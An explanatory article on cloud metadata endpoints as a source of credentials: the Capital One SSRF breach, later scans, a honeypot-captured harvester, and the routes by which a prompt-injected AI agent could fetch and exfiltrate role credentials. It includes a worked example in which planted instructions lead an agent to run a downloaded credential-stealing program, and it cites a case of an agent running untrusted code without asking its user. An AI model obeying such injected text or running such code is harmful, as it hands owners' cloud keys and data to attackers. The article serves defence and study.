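# Cloud Instance Metadata Endpoints as a Source of Credentials for Hijacked AI Agents

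## What is a cloud metadata endpoint, and why does it give out credentials?

A cloud metadata endpoint is a local network address where software on a rented cloud machine can look up facts about the machine and get temporary keys to the customer's cloud account. The web service at that address is called the instance metadata service, or IMDS. Most cloud providers run one, usually at 169.254.169.254, and ordinary programs rely on it. Security engineers worry about it because any software on the machine can usually get the keys. That software can now include AI agents, which spend much of their time reading web pages and files written by strangers.

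### Machines, accounts and keys

A cloud virtual machine is a software-based computer that runs on a physical server owned by the cloud provider. A program called the hypervisor divides the server's processors and memory among several virtual machines. Each has its own operating system and behaves like a separate computer to the software running on it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells virtual machines under the name EC2 and calls each one an instance. Google Cloud sells them as Compute Engine, and Microsoft's cloud is Azure.

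Customers rarely rent only a machine. The same account may also hold databases, backups and stored files, which AWS keeps in containers called buckets, and it may have permission to start or delete other machines. Programs reach all of this through the provider's programming interface (API), and their requests must include a credential that proves who is asking. For example, a web shop that runs on an EC2 instance needs a credential to fetch its product photos from a private bucket.

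The shop's developers could save a permanent key on the machine's disk. AWS's *Use an IAM role to grant permissions to applications* describes that option mostly as extra work, since somebody has to get the key safely onto every instance and replace it everywhere when it changes. AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2* points out that this is harder when AWS starts instances automatically to meet demand. Every copy of the disk also contains the key. The metadata service was a security improvement over storing keys this way, and AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* says it "solved a big security headache".

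### From role to signed request

AWS uses a role instead of the permanent key. A role is a named set of permissions that a machine or program can take on. Its trust policy determines who may assume the role, and its permissions policy determines what the holder may do. The role is called an instance role on a virtual machine and an execution role on a managed platform for AI agents.

AWS illustrates the normal case with an application that reads photos from a bucket. It runs like this:

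1. An administrator creates a role called Get-pics. The trust policy admits only EC2 instances, and the permissions policy allows read-only access to the photo bucket.
2. A developer launches an instance and gives it the Get-pics role. (Strictly, the instance receives an "instance profile", a container that holds one role.)
3. AWS issues temporary credentials for the role and makes them available through the instance's metadata service.
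4. The application sends a web request to the local address for the role's name, then a further request, with that name in the path, for the role's credentials. Nick Frichette gives this order on the security site Hacking the Cloud. Under IMDSv2, the newer version of Amazon's service, the program must obtain a metadata token beforehand.
5. The application signs its request for a photo with the credentials. AWS checks the signature and the role's permissions, and returns the photo.

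Developers seldom write the code that fetches these credentials. Amazon's programming libraries and command-line tool fetch and use them automatically, and Google's command-line tool recognises the machine's identity without a login. Someone who opens a terminal on such a machine can often run cloud commands right away.

The machine can also have more permissions than the person who runs it. In the photo example, the role has permission to read the bucket, but the developer doesn't. AWS gives the example of an imaginary user, Alice, who may launch instances and use storage buckets but may not touch the account's databases or its permission system. If Alice can launch an instance with a role that covers both, she can log in, collect the role's credentials and use them to do what her own account forbids. Administrators can prevent this by restricting which roles a user may give to a machine.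 But that restriction applies when somebody assigns the role, and doesn't control which program later collects the credentials.

This is worse when several applications run on the same EC2 instance, because an instance can have only one role at a time and they all share it. If the photo application needs to read one bucket and a backup program on the same machine needs to write to another, the role must allow both, and each program gets the other's permissions.

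### What the credential contains and how long it lasts

The reply from Amazon's service is a short block of structured text. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* shows the parts that matter:

- an access key ID, which identifies the key pair;
- a secret access key, which the program uses to compute signatures;
- a session token, which must accompany requests made with temporary keys;
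- an expiry time.

The reply labels the session token "Token", which is easy to confuse with the metadata token of IMDSv2. The session token is part of a cloud credential and is sent with requests to other AWS services. The metadata token works only for requests to the metadata service from the instance that obtained it.

An instance role's credentials usually last six hours, according to the security company Uptycs. AWS replaces them automatically and makes a new set available at least five minutes before the old one expires. Owners cannot shorten this lifetime by changing a role's maximum session length, because that setting does not apply to EC2 role credentials.

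Stolen keys stop working when they expire, and nobody can extend them. A thief who copies one set and then loses access to the machine has some hours to use it. Expiry does little to stop a thief who still controls a program on the machine, because that thief can collect the next set.

The keys also work outside the machine. AWS explains that a caller can use them from elsewhere, for example to test permissions, by supplying the access key, the secret key and the session token. Unless the owner has added rules restricting where the credentials work, a copy on a laptop in another country works as well as the original.

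### Why being inside is enough

The address 169.254.169.254 is in the "link-local" range, which is reserved for traffic between directly connected devices. Internet routers do not forward traffic sent to these addresses, so someone who enters the address on a home computer will not reach anybody's cloud machine. Every cloud machine can use the same address because each reaches only its own metadata service there.

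All three large providers describe this isolation in similar terms. AWS's security bulletin *IMDS impersonation* (2025) says that the EC2 service uses a loopback interface, a network connection from a machine to itself, and that calls never leave the instance. Microsoft's *Azure Instance Metadata Service* says that the address is non-routable and the traffic stays within the host. Google Cloud's *About VM metadata* says that the request and reply stay on the physical server that runs the virtual machine.

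The endpoint relies on that isolation instead of a password, so it treats any request from inside the machine as authorised. AWS's *Use instance metadata to manage your EC2 instance* warns that the data "is not protected by authentication or cryptographic methods" and that potentially any software on the instance can view it. Microsoft describes Azure's interface as "unauthenticated and open to all processes on the VM". Azure and Google require a special header on each request, and AWS's IMDSv2 requires a token, but a local program can supply either.

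So the service cannot distinguish the photo application from a program that an intruder installed on the same machine. Both send the same request, and both receive the role's credentials. Providers leave it to customers to restrict access with local firewall rules or by sandboxing untrusted programs, and Google Cloud tells customers that they must sandbox any process that should not have access.

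Encryption does not stop processes on the machine from using the endpoint either. Google offers an encrypted version of its endpoint on Shielded VMs, a hardened type of machine, where requests use a client certificate. This helps against anyone who impersonates the metadata server or reads the traffic. But Google makes the certificate accessible to every process on the machine so that they can all keep using the service.

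The main exception is Azure's optional Metadata Security Protocol, which runs a small proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy intercepts each metadata request and checks the program that sent it against a list the owner has approved. It signs the requests it accepts, and the metadata service rejects unsigned ones. *Introducing Metadata Security Protocol (MSP)* (Shaik, 2025) announced the protocol's general release on 19 November 2025 and called Azure the first major cloud provider to offer such a check.

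According to the technical documentation, the metadata service stays open to all users of the machine unless the owner writes a custom list. Turning the feature on therefore does not by itself keep the credentials from an unwanted local program, although Shaik describes access as locked down by default. Microsoft's summary, "the trust boundary is the VM itself", still applies to machines without such a list.

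### What else the service returns

Credentials are a small part of what the service offers. On EC2, AWS lists dozens of categories, among them the machine's network addresses, its region, the disk image it started from and the names of its firewall groups. None of these opens a door, but together they give an intruder a fair description of the surroundings. Some other items deserve more attention:

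- The instance identity document records attributes such as the instance's ID and private address. It comes with a cryptographic signature, so that another system can check that the document is genuine.
- Start-up data, which AWS calls user data, is whatever the owner supplied at launch, often a script that configures the machine. AWS tells customers to keep passwords and long-lived keys out of it. They do not always comply, and AWS's *Unsecured Credentials*, an entry in its catalogue of attack techniques, mentions start-up scripts as a place where intruders may find more secrets.
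- Tags are labels that owners attach to machines, such as a project name. EC2 includes them only if the owner has allowed it.

Every EC2 instance also has an instance identity role, separate from any role the owner assigns, and its keys appear in the metadata whether or not anything uses them. These keys let a handful of AWS services recognise the machine and give no other permissions in the account. An engineer who finds keys on a machine that supposedly has no role should check which kind they are before raising an alarm.

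The other clouds return similar data. A sample reply from Microsoft includes the subscription identifier, the administrator's username, the tags and the start-up data. Google lets owners set metadata for a whole project, which then appears on every virtual machine in it. A secret stored there for one machine can therefore be read from all of them.

### Amazon, Azure and Google compared

| Cloud | Metadata endpoint | Identity behind the credential | Credential returned |
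|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon EC2 | 169.254.169.254, or fd00:ec2::254 over IPv6 | Instance role | Access key ID, secret access key and session token |
| Microsoft Azure | 169.254.169.254 | Managed identity | Bearer access token |
| Google Cloud | 169.254.169.254 or metadata.google.internal; fd20:ce::254 on IPv6-only machines | Service account | OAuth 2.0 bearer access token |

Azure's managed identities and Google's service accounts work much like Amazon's instance roles, giving a machine an identity to which its owner can grant permissions. A program using Amazon credentials calculates a signature with its secret key and sends the signature rather than the key. A program on Azure or Google sends the access token itself, which the receiving service accepts from anyone who has it. This difference matters little to a thief, who can use a complete copy of either kind of credential.

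The sample tokens from both Microsoft's *How to use managed identities for Azure resources on an Azure VM* and Google Cloud last 3,599 seconds, or just under an hour, compared with Amazon's six hours. As with Amazon, a program that remains on the machine can request another.

The access a token grants also varies by provider. An Azure token is for one named service, so a program that needs both storage and machine management requests two tokens. But an Azure machine can have several managed identities, and any code on it can request tokens for all of them. By default, Google's service returns a token with every scope the owner has set for the machine's service account.

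### Agents, sandboxes and forged requests

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as opening pages, editing files and running commands. The cloud virtual machine or sandbox where it does this is called its agent desktop. If the owner has given that machine a role, every program on it can use the role, including the agent's.

Prompt injection is text that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions when the agent reads it in a source such as a web page, an email or a code comment. An agent is hijacked if it is carrying out such instructions or if its machine is running an attacker's code. That code can get onto the machine without fooling the model, for example through a malicious software package.

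Many agent sandboxes run in a microVM, a lightweight virtual machine. It has a built-in metadata service, MMDS, which behaves much like IMDS. Amazon's managed agent platform, AgentCore, runs its agents, code sandboxes and browsers in microVMs, so who may collect credentials matters there too. Those credentials belong to an execution role instead of an instance role.

An attacker can sometimes reach a metadata endpoint without running anything on the machine. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), the attacker tricks a server into sending a web request that the attacker chooses. Suppose a website fetches any link a visitor submits and displays a preview. If an attacker submits the metadata address and the server doesn't block it, the server fetches it and displays the reply. AWS warns that web proxies, page validators and some XML processors, which all make requests on other people's behalf,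 can be exposed in this way. An SSRF request comes from inside the machine, which was all that the original version of Amazon's metadata service checked when an attacker used SSRF against the bank Capital One in 2019.

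## What do the Capital One breach and later attacks show?

The Capital One breach showed that an attacker can get a machine's cloud credentials without logging in to the machine, and that the damage depends on what the machine's role permits. In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, used a misconfigured firewall at the American bank to get the credentials of the firewall's role. She used them to copy data about roughly 100 million people from the bank's storage on AWS. Attackers have kept looking for metadata credentials since, and in 2026 researchers caught a program that tries to collect them from servers running AI software.

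### How the breach unfolded

A web application firewall is a program that inspects the requests visitors send to a website, blocks those that look malicious, and passes the rest to the servers behind it. Capital One ran one on AWS and gave it an IAM role.

Thompson had worked on Amazon's storage service, S3, but left more than two years before the attacks. She ran a script that scanned millions of AWS addresses for vulnerable systems, according to the appeals court's opinion in her case, *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (Forrest and Sung, 2025). Prosecutors wrote in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) that she was looking for firewalls mistakenly set up to let commands from outside reach a server and run there. Capital One was one of many AWS customers she found this way.

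The usual account of what happened next has four steps:

1. Thompson sent the firewall a request, and the firewall relayed it to the metadata endpoint.
2. The endpoint returned temporary credentials for the firewall's role, because the request came from inside the machine.
3. Thompson used the credentials from outside to list the bank's storage buckets. There were more than 700.
4. She copied files from buckets that the role could read to a server at her home.

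Most of the detail comes from *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (Martini, 2019), by the FBI agent on the case. Martini relied heavily on a file on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, at an address that included Thompson's full name. The file contained three commands, which obtained the role's credentials, listed the buckets and copied their contents. Capital One tried the commands and found that they worked.

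| Date in 2019 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 March | Someone using a commercial VPN service tries to reach the bank's data |
| 22 March | The intruder lists the buckets several times and starts copying credit card applications; the theft continues on 23 March |
| 21 April | The intruder lists the buckets again; the GitHub file carries this date |
| June | Thompson sends private messages about the stolen data to Kat Valentine, a security professional |
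| 17 July | An outsider emails the bank about the GitHub file |
| 19 July | The bank confirms the intrusion |
| 29 July | The FBI arrests Thompson |

Capital One discovered the theft after 119 days, and only because somebody reported it. Its own logs had recorded the intrusion from the start. Martini noted that the firewall's role did not normally list buckets. On 22 March, the listing requests also came from what he believed were exit points of Tor, a network that hides a user's address. An alert on either the unusual requests or their Tor origin could have exposed the theft that day.

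The credentials expired after six hours, but that did not help much either, because the intruder could get new ones while the firewall was still misconfigured. The listing on 21 April almost certainly used a newer set than the copying in March.

### The losses and the penalties

Capital One says the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. Most of the data came from credit card applications made between 2005 and early 2019, and included names, addresses, dates of birth and self-reported income. The intruder also got about 140,000 US Social Security numbers, 80,000 linked bank account numbers and a million Canadian Social Insurance Numbers. Martini's figures, from early in the investigation, were somewhat lower. In January 2021 the bank discovered about 4,700 more people whose Social Security numbers were in the stolen files. The bank says the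 government believes it has recovered the data and has no evidence that anyone used it for fraud.

The bank had encrypted some fields or replaced them with stand-in values called tokens, but it had not tokenised names, addresses or credit histories. Encrypting everything in storage might not have helped. According to *New Class Action Over 2019 Capital One Data Breach*, customers who sued argued that a role's credentials automatically decrypt the data the role is allowed to read. If so, a thief with those credentials receives readable files. Tokens give better protection here because a copied file contains only the stand-ins.

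Capital One was the largest known victim, but Thompson obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations and took data from at least 30 of them. Prosecutors listed a state agency, a foreign telecommunications group, a public research university and a company that sells threat protection among the victims. Forrest and Sung say that she downloaded data where the credentials allowed it, so limited permissions may partly explain why she did not take data from more of the organisations.

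She also used stolen credentials to start virtual servers in customers' accounts and mine cryptocurrency, which she kept while the customers paid for the servers. An attacker can therefore profit from stealing the credentials of a role that can start servers, even if that role can't read any data.

The penalties fell mainly on the bank and on Thompson:

- **The regulator's fine.** On 6 August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million. OCC (2020) gave as its reasons that the bank had moved major systems to the cloud without an effective way of assessing the risks, and had been slow to correct the problems.
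- **The customers' lawsuit.** Customers sued both Capital One and Amazon for negligence, among other claims, as *In re Capital One Consumer (2022)* records. In September 2020 a judge rejected most of the two companies' arguments for dismissing the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Can't Avoid Consumer Claims From Capital One Cloud Hack* (2020). A federal court gave preliminary approval to a settlement on 7 February 2022 and entered final judgment that September.
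- **The conviction.** In June 2022 a jury convicted Thompson on one count of wire fraud and six of computer fraud and abuse. The trial judge sentenced her to the roughly 100 days she had already spent in custody and five years of probation. The appeals court threw out that sentence in March 2025 as unreasonably light. But CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker* reports that the same judge then gave her time served again, with five years of supervised release, and kept an order to repay $40.7 million.

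### What the court records leave out

Martini's account of the intrusion and the prosecutors' account of the scheme both describe a firewall that let commands through to a server, and a command that obtained a role's credentials. Neither mentions the metadata service or SSRF, so other sources are needed to learn where the credentials came from.

The best evidence that Thompson used SSRF comes from Amazon. Stephen Schmidt, then AWS's chief security officer, wrote to Senator Ron Wyden on 13 August 2019 that "we believe a SSRF attack was used". CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On 'Defective' AWS Cloud Services* quotes the letter.

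The link to the metadata service comes from an account that Krebs on Security, a cybercrime news site, published within days of the arrest. An unnamed source with direct knowledge of the investigation told the site that the firewall was ModSecurity, an open-source product, and that the intruder had tricked it into relaying requests to the metadata service. The site also reported that the firewall's role could list and read the files in any bucket, whereas Martini wrote only that the role gave access to "certain" buckets.

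The metadata explanation is very likely right. It accounts for how a request to a firewall could return the credentials of the firewall's role, it fits Amazon's belief that SSRF was involved, and security specialists now treat it as established. But it is based on reporting, not the charges, and the public record does not show which kinds of request the firewall would relay, which makes it harder to settle the argument over who was to blame.

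### Was it Capital One's fault or Amazon's?

Amazon blamed the bank's configuration. It denied to Krebs on Security that the metadata service, or Amazon's system of roles and permissions, had caused the breach "in any way". Schmidt's letter was a little less absolute. He called SSRF "not the primary factor" and said the bank had made two mistakes, misconfiguring its firewall and granting permissions that were "likely broader than intended". In his view, SSRF was one of several methods an intruder could have used after getting past the firewall.

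Evan Johnson, a product security manager at the internet company Cloudflare, disagreed. He argued that SSRF had become the most serious weakness for organisations using public clouds, and that AWS had no built-in protection against it. He said that Capital One's firewall did not come with rules for detecting SSRF either. Johnson wanted Amazon to require extra identifying information in every metadata request, as Google already did, though he accepted that this could break a lot of existing software.

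In October 2019 Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to investigate. In *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from Wyden's office, they argued that Amazon "shares some responsibility" for the theft because it knew, or should have known, about the weakness. They pointed out in their letter that Google had included mandatory protection since 2013 and Microsoft since 2017. According to CIO Dive, the senators also wrote that one researcher had demonstrated the problem publicly in 2014, and that another had warned Amazon directly in August 2018 and recommended precautions like those of its competitors. An Amazon spokesperson dismissed the letter as baseless and a bid for publicity.

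Whatever one thinks of the metadata service, it is hard to deny that Capital One was partly to blame. A firewall has little reason to read credit card applications, and if the firewall's role had not allowed this, the stolen credentials would have been of little use for stealing them.

Amazon's claim that SSRF was a later and replaceable step is weaker. If Krebs on Security's source was right, the misconfigured firewall itself relayed the forged request, so getting through the firewall and using SSRF were the same step. In that case, a metadata service that rejected plain requests might have stopped the attack.

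Amazon has a better case if Thompson could run her own programs on the server, because she could then also have supplied any header or token the service required. Martini's phrase about commands being "executed by that server" may suggest that she could, but the available evidence doesn't settle which description is more accurate. The difference also matters for AI agents, since many can run programs on their own machines.

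Schmidt also wrote that Amazon knew of no other "noteworthy" SSRF compromises of its customers, though Banking Dive reports that he allowed there might have been a few small ones nobody had told Amazon about. That looks optimistic, given that Thompson collected the credentials of 200 or more organisations. Amazon may not have known about most of them in August 2019, but that would suggest customers seldom notice this kind of theft.

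Amazon released IMDSv2 later in 2019, with a metadata token close to what Johnson had asked for. The release was not an admission of fault, and the customers' lawsuit ended in a settlement, without a verdict on Amazon's responsibility.

### Attackers are still looking for metadata credentials

Attackers were still targeting IMDSv1 more than five years after the release of IMDSv2. BeyondMachines' *Hacking campaign targets Amazon EC2 instance metadata via SSRF* (2025) summarises research by F5 Labs, the research arm of a network security company, into a campaign that ran from 13 to 25 March 2025. The attackers looked for EC2-hosted websites with SSRF flaws and tried to use those flaws to get role credentials from IMDSv1.

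Other attempts are less selective. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks across the internet, recorded two waves of them in 2026. On 19 August, Ullrich (2026) reported in *Simple Scans for Cloud Metadata Service* that a widespread scan was trying to make websites fetch the metadata address and return the machine's role credentials. He could not match the requests to any known flaw. The scanner seemed to be looking for sites that would fetch any link they receive.

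The earlier wave, on 15 and 16 March, was small but more worrying. */proxy/ URL scans with IP addresses* (Ullrich, 2026) lists 23 requests to decoy servers from someone looking for badly configured proxies, which are programs that forward other people's requests. Seventeen were for role credentials and six were for the instance identity document. Some used alternative forms of the metadata address to get past simple filters.

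An ordinary SSRF flaw usually lets an attacker choose an address and little else, and Ullrich considers it highly unlikely that such a flaw would get past IMDSv2. A full proxy may also forward the request type and headers the attacker chooses, and he warns that IMDSv2 may not stop that. He says a badly configured web application firewall can act as such a proxy. IMDSv2 therefore might not have prevented the Capital One breach, depending on what the company's firewall forwarded.

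These logs record attempts but don't measure how often attackers succeed. Given these attempts, the owner of a public website on a cloud machine should expect strangers to test it for this flaw, even if nobody is targeting the owner in particular.

### The harvester aimed at AI servers

The attack most relevant to people who run AI systems did not need SSRF. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes a honeypot, a decoy server built only to record what attackers do to it. The honeypot imitates software that companies use to run AI models and connect them to tools, but it contains no model and never runs anything a visitor sends.

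The decoy received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses over eight weeks between May and July 2026. Most were routine probes, and 71% of the addresses sent only one request. But three addresses sent a combined 601 requests carrying a program that searches for credentials.

The attackers aimed these requests at InferD's imitation of LiteLLM, a gateway that lets a company's software use language models from many providers. LiteLLM has a function for testing whether a connected tool works, and testing some tools involves starting a program on the server. If a real server leaves that function exposed, an outsider who can reach it can choose the program. The researchers decoded what the attackers had sent and worked out what it would have done on a real machine:

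- It would have searched running programs, configuration files and stored secrets for keys to AI services, cloud accounts and other products.
- It would have asked Amazon's metadata service for the machine's role credentials, with code for both IMDSv2 and IMDSv1. It also covered the similar services that Amazon provides for containers, which are isolated packages of software that share a machine.
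- It would have used the cloud identity to look for more passwords and keys in secret managers, the services where companies store them.
- It would have sent everything back inside the reply to the attacker's own request.

The harvester's developers built in support for IMDSv2, Amazon's main response to SSRF. Their program would run on the machine itself, where it could request a metadata token. Many companies watch for unusual outgoing connections, but the program would not open one to return its results. Hammouchi and Lenzini recommend checking the content of replies instead.

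The harvester also changed quickly. Three days after the original version appeared, the researchers received a larger one that also queried Azure's metadata service and searched Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. The two programs were about 93% similar. The original came from a mobile network in Tunisia and the newer one from two addresses at a hosting company in Germany, but all three senders used the same unusual text to identify their software. They probably shared a tool, although the researchers could not tell whether they were the same people.

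InferD ran none of this code, so the attackers got no credentials from it. The researchers do not estimate how common such attacks are, since they had one server and saw only three senders. The capture establishes that somebody has built a tool for taking cloud credentials from AI infrastructure, is improving it, and is sending it to servers on the open internet.

### Has anyone done this through a prompt-injected agent?

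None of the attacks above came through an AI agent that followed injected instructions. Thompson exploited a firewall, the scanners looked for vulnerable websites and proxies, and the people who sent the harvester tried to start a program directly on a gateway. Hammouchi and Lenzini wrote in 2026 that prompt injection was still documented mostly under controlled conditions. The published tests of agent platforms are examples of such documentation.

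That is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because InferD had no model for an attacker to manipulate and recorded no extended sessions of agents using tools. A company whose agent leaked its machine's credentials might also not notice or might choose not to publish the details. Capital One did not notice its own breach for almost four months.

The harvester shows that an attacker would need little new software to exploit a hijacked agent. Hammouchi and Lenzini found that it did not depend on how an attacker got it to run. If an attacker persuaded an agent to run it on an agent desktop, it could send the metadata service the same requests it would send from a LiteLLM server.

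## How can a hijacked agent reach the metadata endpoint?

A hijacked agent can reach the metadata endpoint through a tool that fetches web pages, the browser on its desktop, or a program or command that runs on the machine. Running code gives an attacker by far the most control. A defence that closes one route may leave another open, so an owner needs to know which routes an agent has.

The routes differ in how much of the request the attacker can choose. Every web request has an address, a method (such as GET to read something or PUT to send something), and headers, which carry extra information for the receiving service. IMDSv1 answers a plain GET, but IMDSv2 requires software to obtain a metadata token with a PUT and then send that token in a header. The attacker also needs some way to receive the reply.

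### The web-fetching tool

Many agents have a tool that takes a web address and returns the page's text to the model. If planted instructions cause the agent to fetch the metadata address, the tool sends the request from wherever it is running. This closely resembles the SSRF attack on a website that previews links. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026), a survey of the field, lists SSRF among the threats to tool-using agents.

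Which credentials are at risk depends on where the tool runs, because 169.254.169.254 always leads to the metadata service of the machine that sends the request. A tool on the agent desktop exposes the desktop's role. If the AI company runs the tool on its own servers, any credentials at risk are the AI company's. Some customers run their tools on a separate server, which exposes that server's role instead, and that role may have more permissions than the desktop's.

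An attacker can choose the address that a simple fetching tool requests, but the tool sends only GET requests with its own headers, so it can't obtain a metadata token. A tool for calling web APIs may also let the model set the method and headers, which gives an attacker who controls the model control of both. Tools with similar names can differ in this respect, so owners should check which parameters each one accepts.

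The endpoint's reply goes to the model, whereas a link preview would show it directly to the attacker. The agent must therefore take the extra step of sending the credentials on, for example in an email or a web form, and the model may refuse. But an agent can use one reply to write the next request, which helps when a metadata service gives out the role's name first and the credentials only in a second reply.

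### The browser on the agent desktop

A computer-use agent operates a graphical desktop, usually by looking at screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* warns that attackers can exploit a browser agent's ability to open addresses, fill in forms, click and download files. Opening an address is enough to query IMDSv1, because the browser sends a GET request from inside the machine and displays the reply as text.

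The attacker controls little beyond the address. Typing an address or clicking a link sends a GET with the browser's usual headers, and a web form can send a POST but not a PUT. Ordinary browsing therefore doesn't get a metadata token.

A malicious page might try to query the endpoint itself, with a script, and leave the agent out of it. The browser's cross-origin rules are there to prevent this. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port that a page comes from, and the rules limit what a script from one origin can do with another:

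- The script may be able to send a simple GET to the metadata address, but the browser hides the reply from it unless the metadata service has agreed to share replies with other origins.
- If the script wants to send a PUT or add a special header, the browser asks the service for permission first and drops the request if it gets none. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* notes that MMDS, the metadata service in Amazon's agent sandboxes, does not give that permission.

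Browsers have these rules because people stay logged in to many sites at once, and a page on one site should not be able to read someone's email on another. The rules restrict scripts on pages, but not the person at the keyboard or an agent that has taken that person's place. An agent can open the metadata address in one tab, copy what it sees, and paste it into a form on the attacker's page in another. Using the clipboard also avoids the mistakes it might make retyping a long session token from a screenshot.

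All this assumes that the agent can only click and type. Software that drives a browser through its automation interface works below the page, where it can change a request's method and headers. BeyondTrust used that kind of control to read a role's credentials through an AgentCore browser. If an agent can write automation scripts or use the browser's developer tools, its owner should assume that an attacker can send almost any request.

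### Code running on the machine

Attackers used this route long before there were AI agents. *Suspicious Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) API Request*, a guide to a detection rule from the security company Elastic, describes a common pattern in which an attacker gets code running on a virtual machine and then uses a command-line tool or script to collect the role's credentials. Getting code to run is the hard part, and a hijacked agent can do it for the attacker by running a downloaded program or typing a command into a terminal.

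Code on the machine can choose the address, method, headers and order of its requests, so it can obtain a metadata token just as legitimate software does. It can read the reply directly and send it over any connection the machine allows. Browsers enforce cross-origin rules, but the metadata service and the network do not, so these rules don't stop a program that opens its own connection.

A hijacked agent can request credentials from the metadata endpoint by typing a command or by running a downloaded program. If it types the command, the metadata address and the credentials appear in the terminal, so the model may recognise what is happening and stop. If it runs a downloaded program, the model decides only whether to start it. Everything after that happens without the model, so its safety training no longer helps.

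Agents sometimes start such programs. In *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code*, the security researcher veganmosfet (2026) asked Anthropic's coding agent to summarise a code repository that contained only a simple README file. In some runs, planted text led the agent to execute untrusted code without asking the user, sometimes after a brief look at the program. In two of the ten runs, the agent looked more carefully and refused, and four runs triggered safety classifiers. The researcher thought the older Claude Opus 4.8 was probably easier to fool.

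### What the attacker controls on each route

| | Web-fetching tool | Browser on the desktop | Code on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | Yes, unless the tool filters it | Yes, unless the browser blocks it | Yes |
| Method | Usually GET only | GET, or POST through a form | Any |
| Headers | Usually none | None in ordinary browsing | Any |
| Who reads the reply | The model | The agent, but not the attacker's page | The attacker's program |
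| How the reply gets out | The agent must pass it on | The agent must pass it on | The program can send it, if the network allows |

An agent desktop with a browser and a terminal has at least two of these routes, and often all three. Restricting the fetching tool there gives little protection if the agent can still run any program it downloads.

### A worked example

Suppose a company uses a computer-use agent to compare suppliers' prices. The agent works on an EC2 desktop with a browser and a terminal, and it checks the prices it finds against the company's contracts, which are in a storage bucket. The desktop's instance role can read that one bucket and nothing else. An attack could go like this:

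1. The agent opens a supplier's page where an attacker has planted instructions. They say that the price list needs a special viewer, and they link to a download.
2. The agent downloads the viewer and runs it.
3. The program gets a metadata token, asks for the role's name, and collects the role's temporary credentials.
4. The program sends the credentials to the attacker's server.
5. The attacker uses them from another computer to copy the contracts.

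The credentials leave the machine only if four conditions hold:

- **The injection succeeds.** The agent has to read the planted text, follow it and run the program. The attack fails here if the model refuses, if a safety filter steps in, or if the desktop doesn't let the agent run unfamiliar software.
- **The endpoint is reachable.** It is by default, but the owner may have turned the service off or blocked it for the account that the agent uses.
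- **The machine has a role.** If it has none, the program finds no role credentials to take. BeyondTrust reports the same of AgentCore code sandboxes and browsers that customers create without a role.
- **There is a way out.** This agent has to visit suppliers' websites, so the desktop probably allows outgoing web traffic to a wide range of addresses. Even if the program can't connect to the attacker's server, it could save the credentials in a file and rely on the hijacked agent to upload it.

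Whether the injection succeeds is a matter of chance, but the other three conditions depend on how the owner has set up the machine and stay the same however often the attacker tries. If all three hold, the chance of losing the credentials is roughly the chance that the agent runs the program. If the desktop has no role, the attacker can't steal role credentials from it, even if every injection succeeds.

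Keeping the credentials on the machine would not necessarily protect the contracts. The program could use the credentials on the desktop to read the bucket, then send out the documents instead of the credentials. A hijacked agent could also leak any contract it opens for its normal work, without touching the metadata endpoint. With stolen credentials, however, the attacker no longer needs the agent and can go through the whole bucket from elsewhere until the credentials expire, even if somebody shuts the desktop down.

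### How often do agents follow planted instructions?

Success rates published in 2026 for attacks on computer-use agents range from less than 0.1% to about 18% per attempt, depending on the model and the attacker. These rates measure how often attackers hijack the agent, not how often they steal credentials, so in the example the rates help to estimate only the first of the four conditions.

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a safety report from September 2026. The tests used Shade, a tool from the security company Gray Swan that improves its attacks by learning from how models respond. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios. The results below are for models without Anthropic's additional filter for injected text:

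| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, with thinking | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5, with thinking | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with thinking | 2.25% | 4 of 14 |
| Claude Fable 5, with thinking | 2.50% | 6 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5, without thinking | 3.57% | 4 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, without thinking | 4.86% | 7 of 14 |

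"Thinking" here means the model reasons at length before it acts. When Sonnet 5 ran without thinking, the filter cut its rate from 4.86% to 1.04%. The filter made no difference to Fable 5.1, which had failed only twice in 2,800 attempts without it.

Successful attacks cluster in particular scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 4.86% chance of success, 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once in every scenario, yet none succeeded in half of Sonnet 5's scenarios. All five successes against Opus 5 with thinking came in a single scenario. An attack with a low average success rate can therefore still work repeatedly on a particular task or page layout, and an attacker needs to find only one such task or layout.

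These models seem much harder to hijack than those from the start of the year. VentureBeat reported in February that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, working on a graphical desktop with thinking on, succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those two rates match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, so the test may have been much like the one in September, though the attacker may have changed in between. Anthropic has since released a newer model, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI describes its GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

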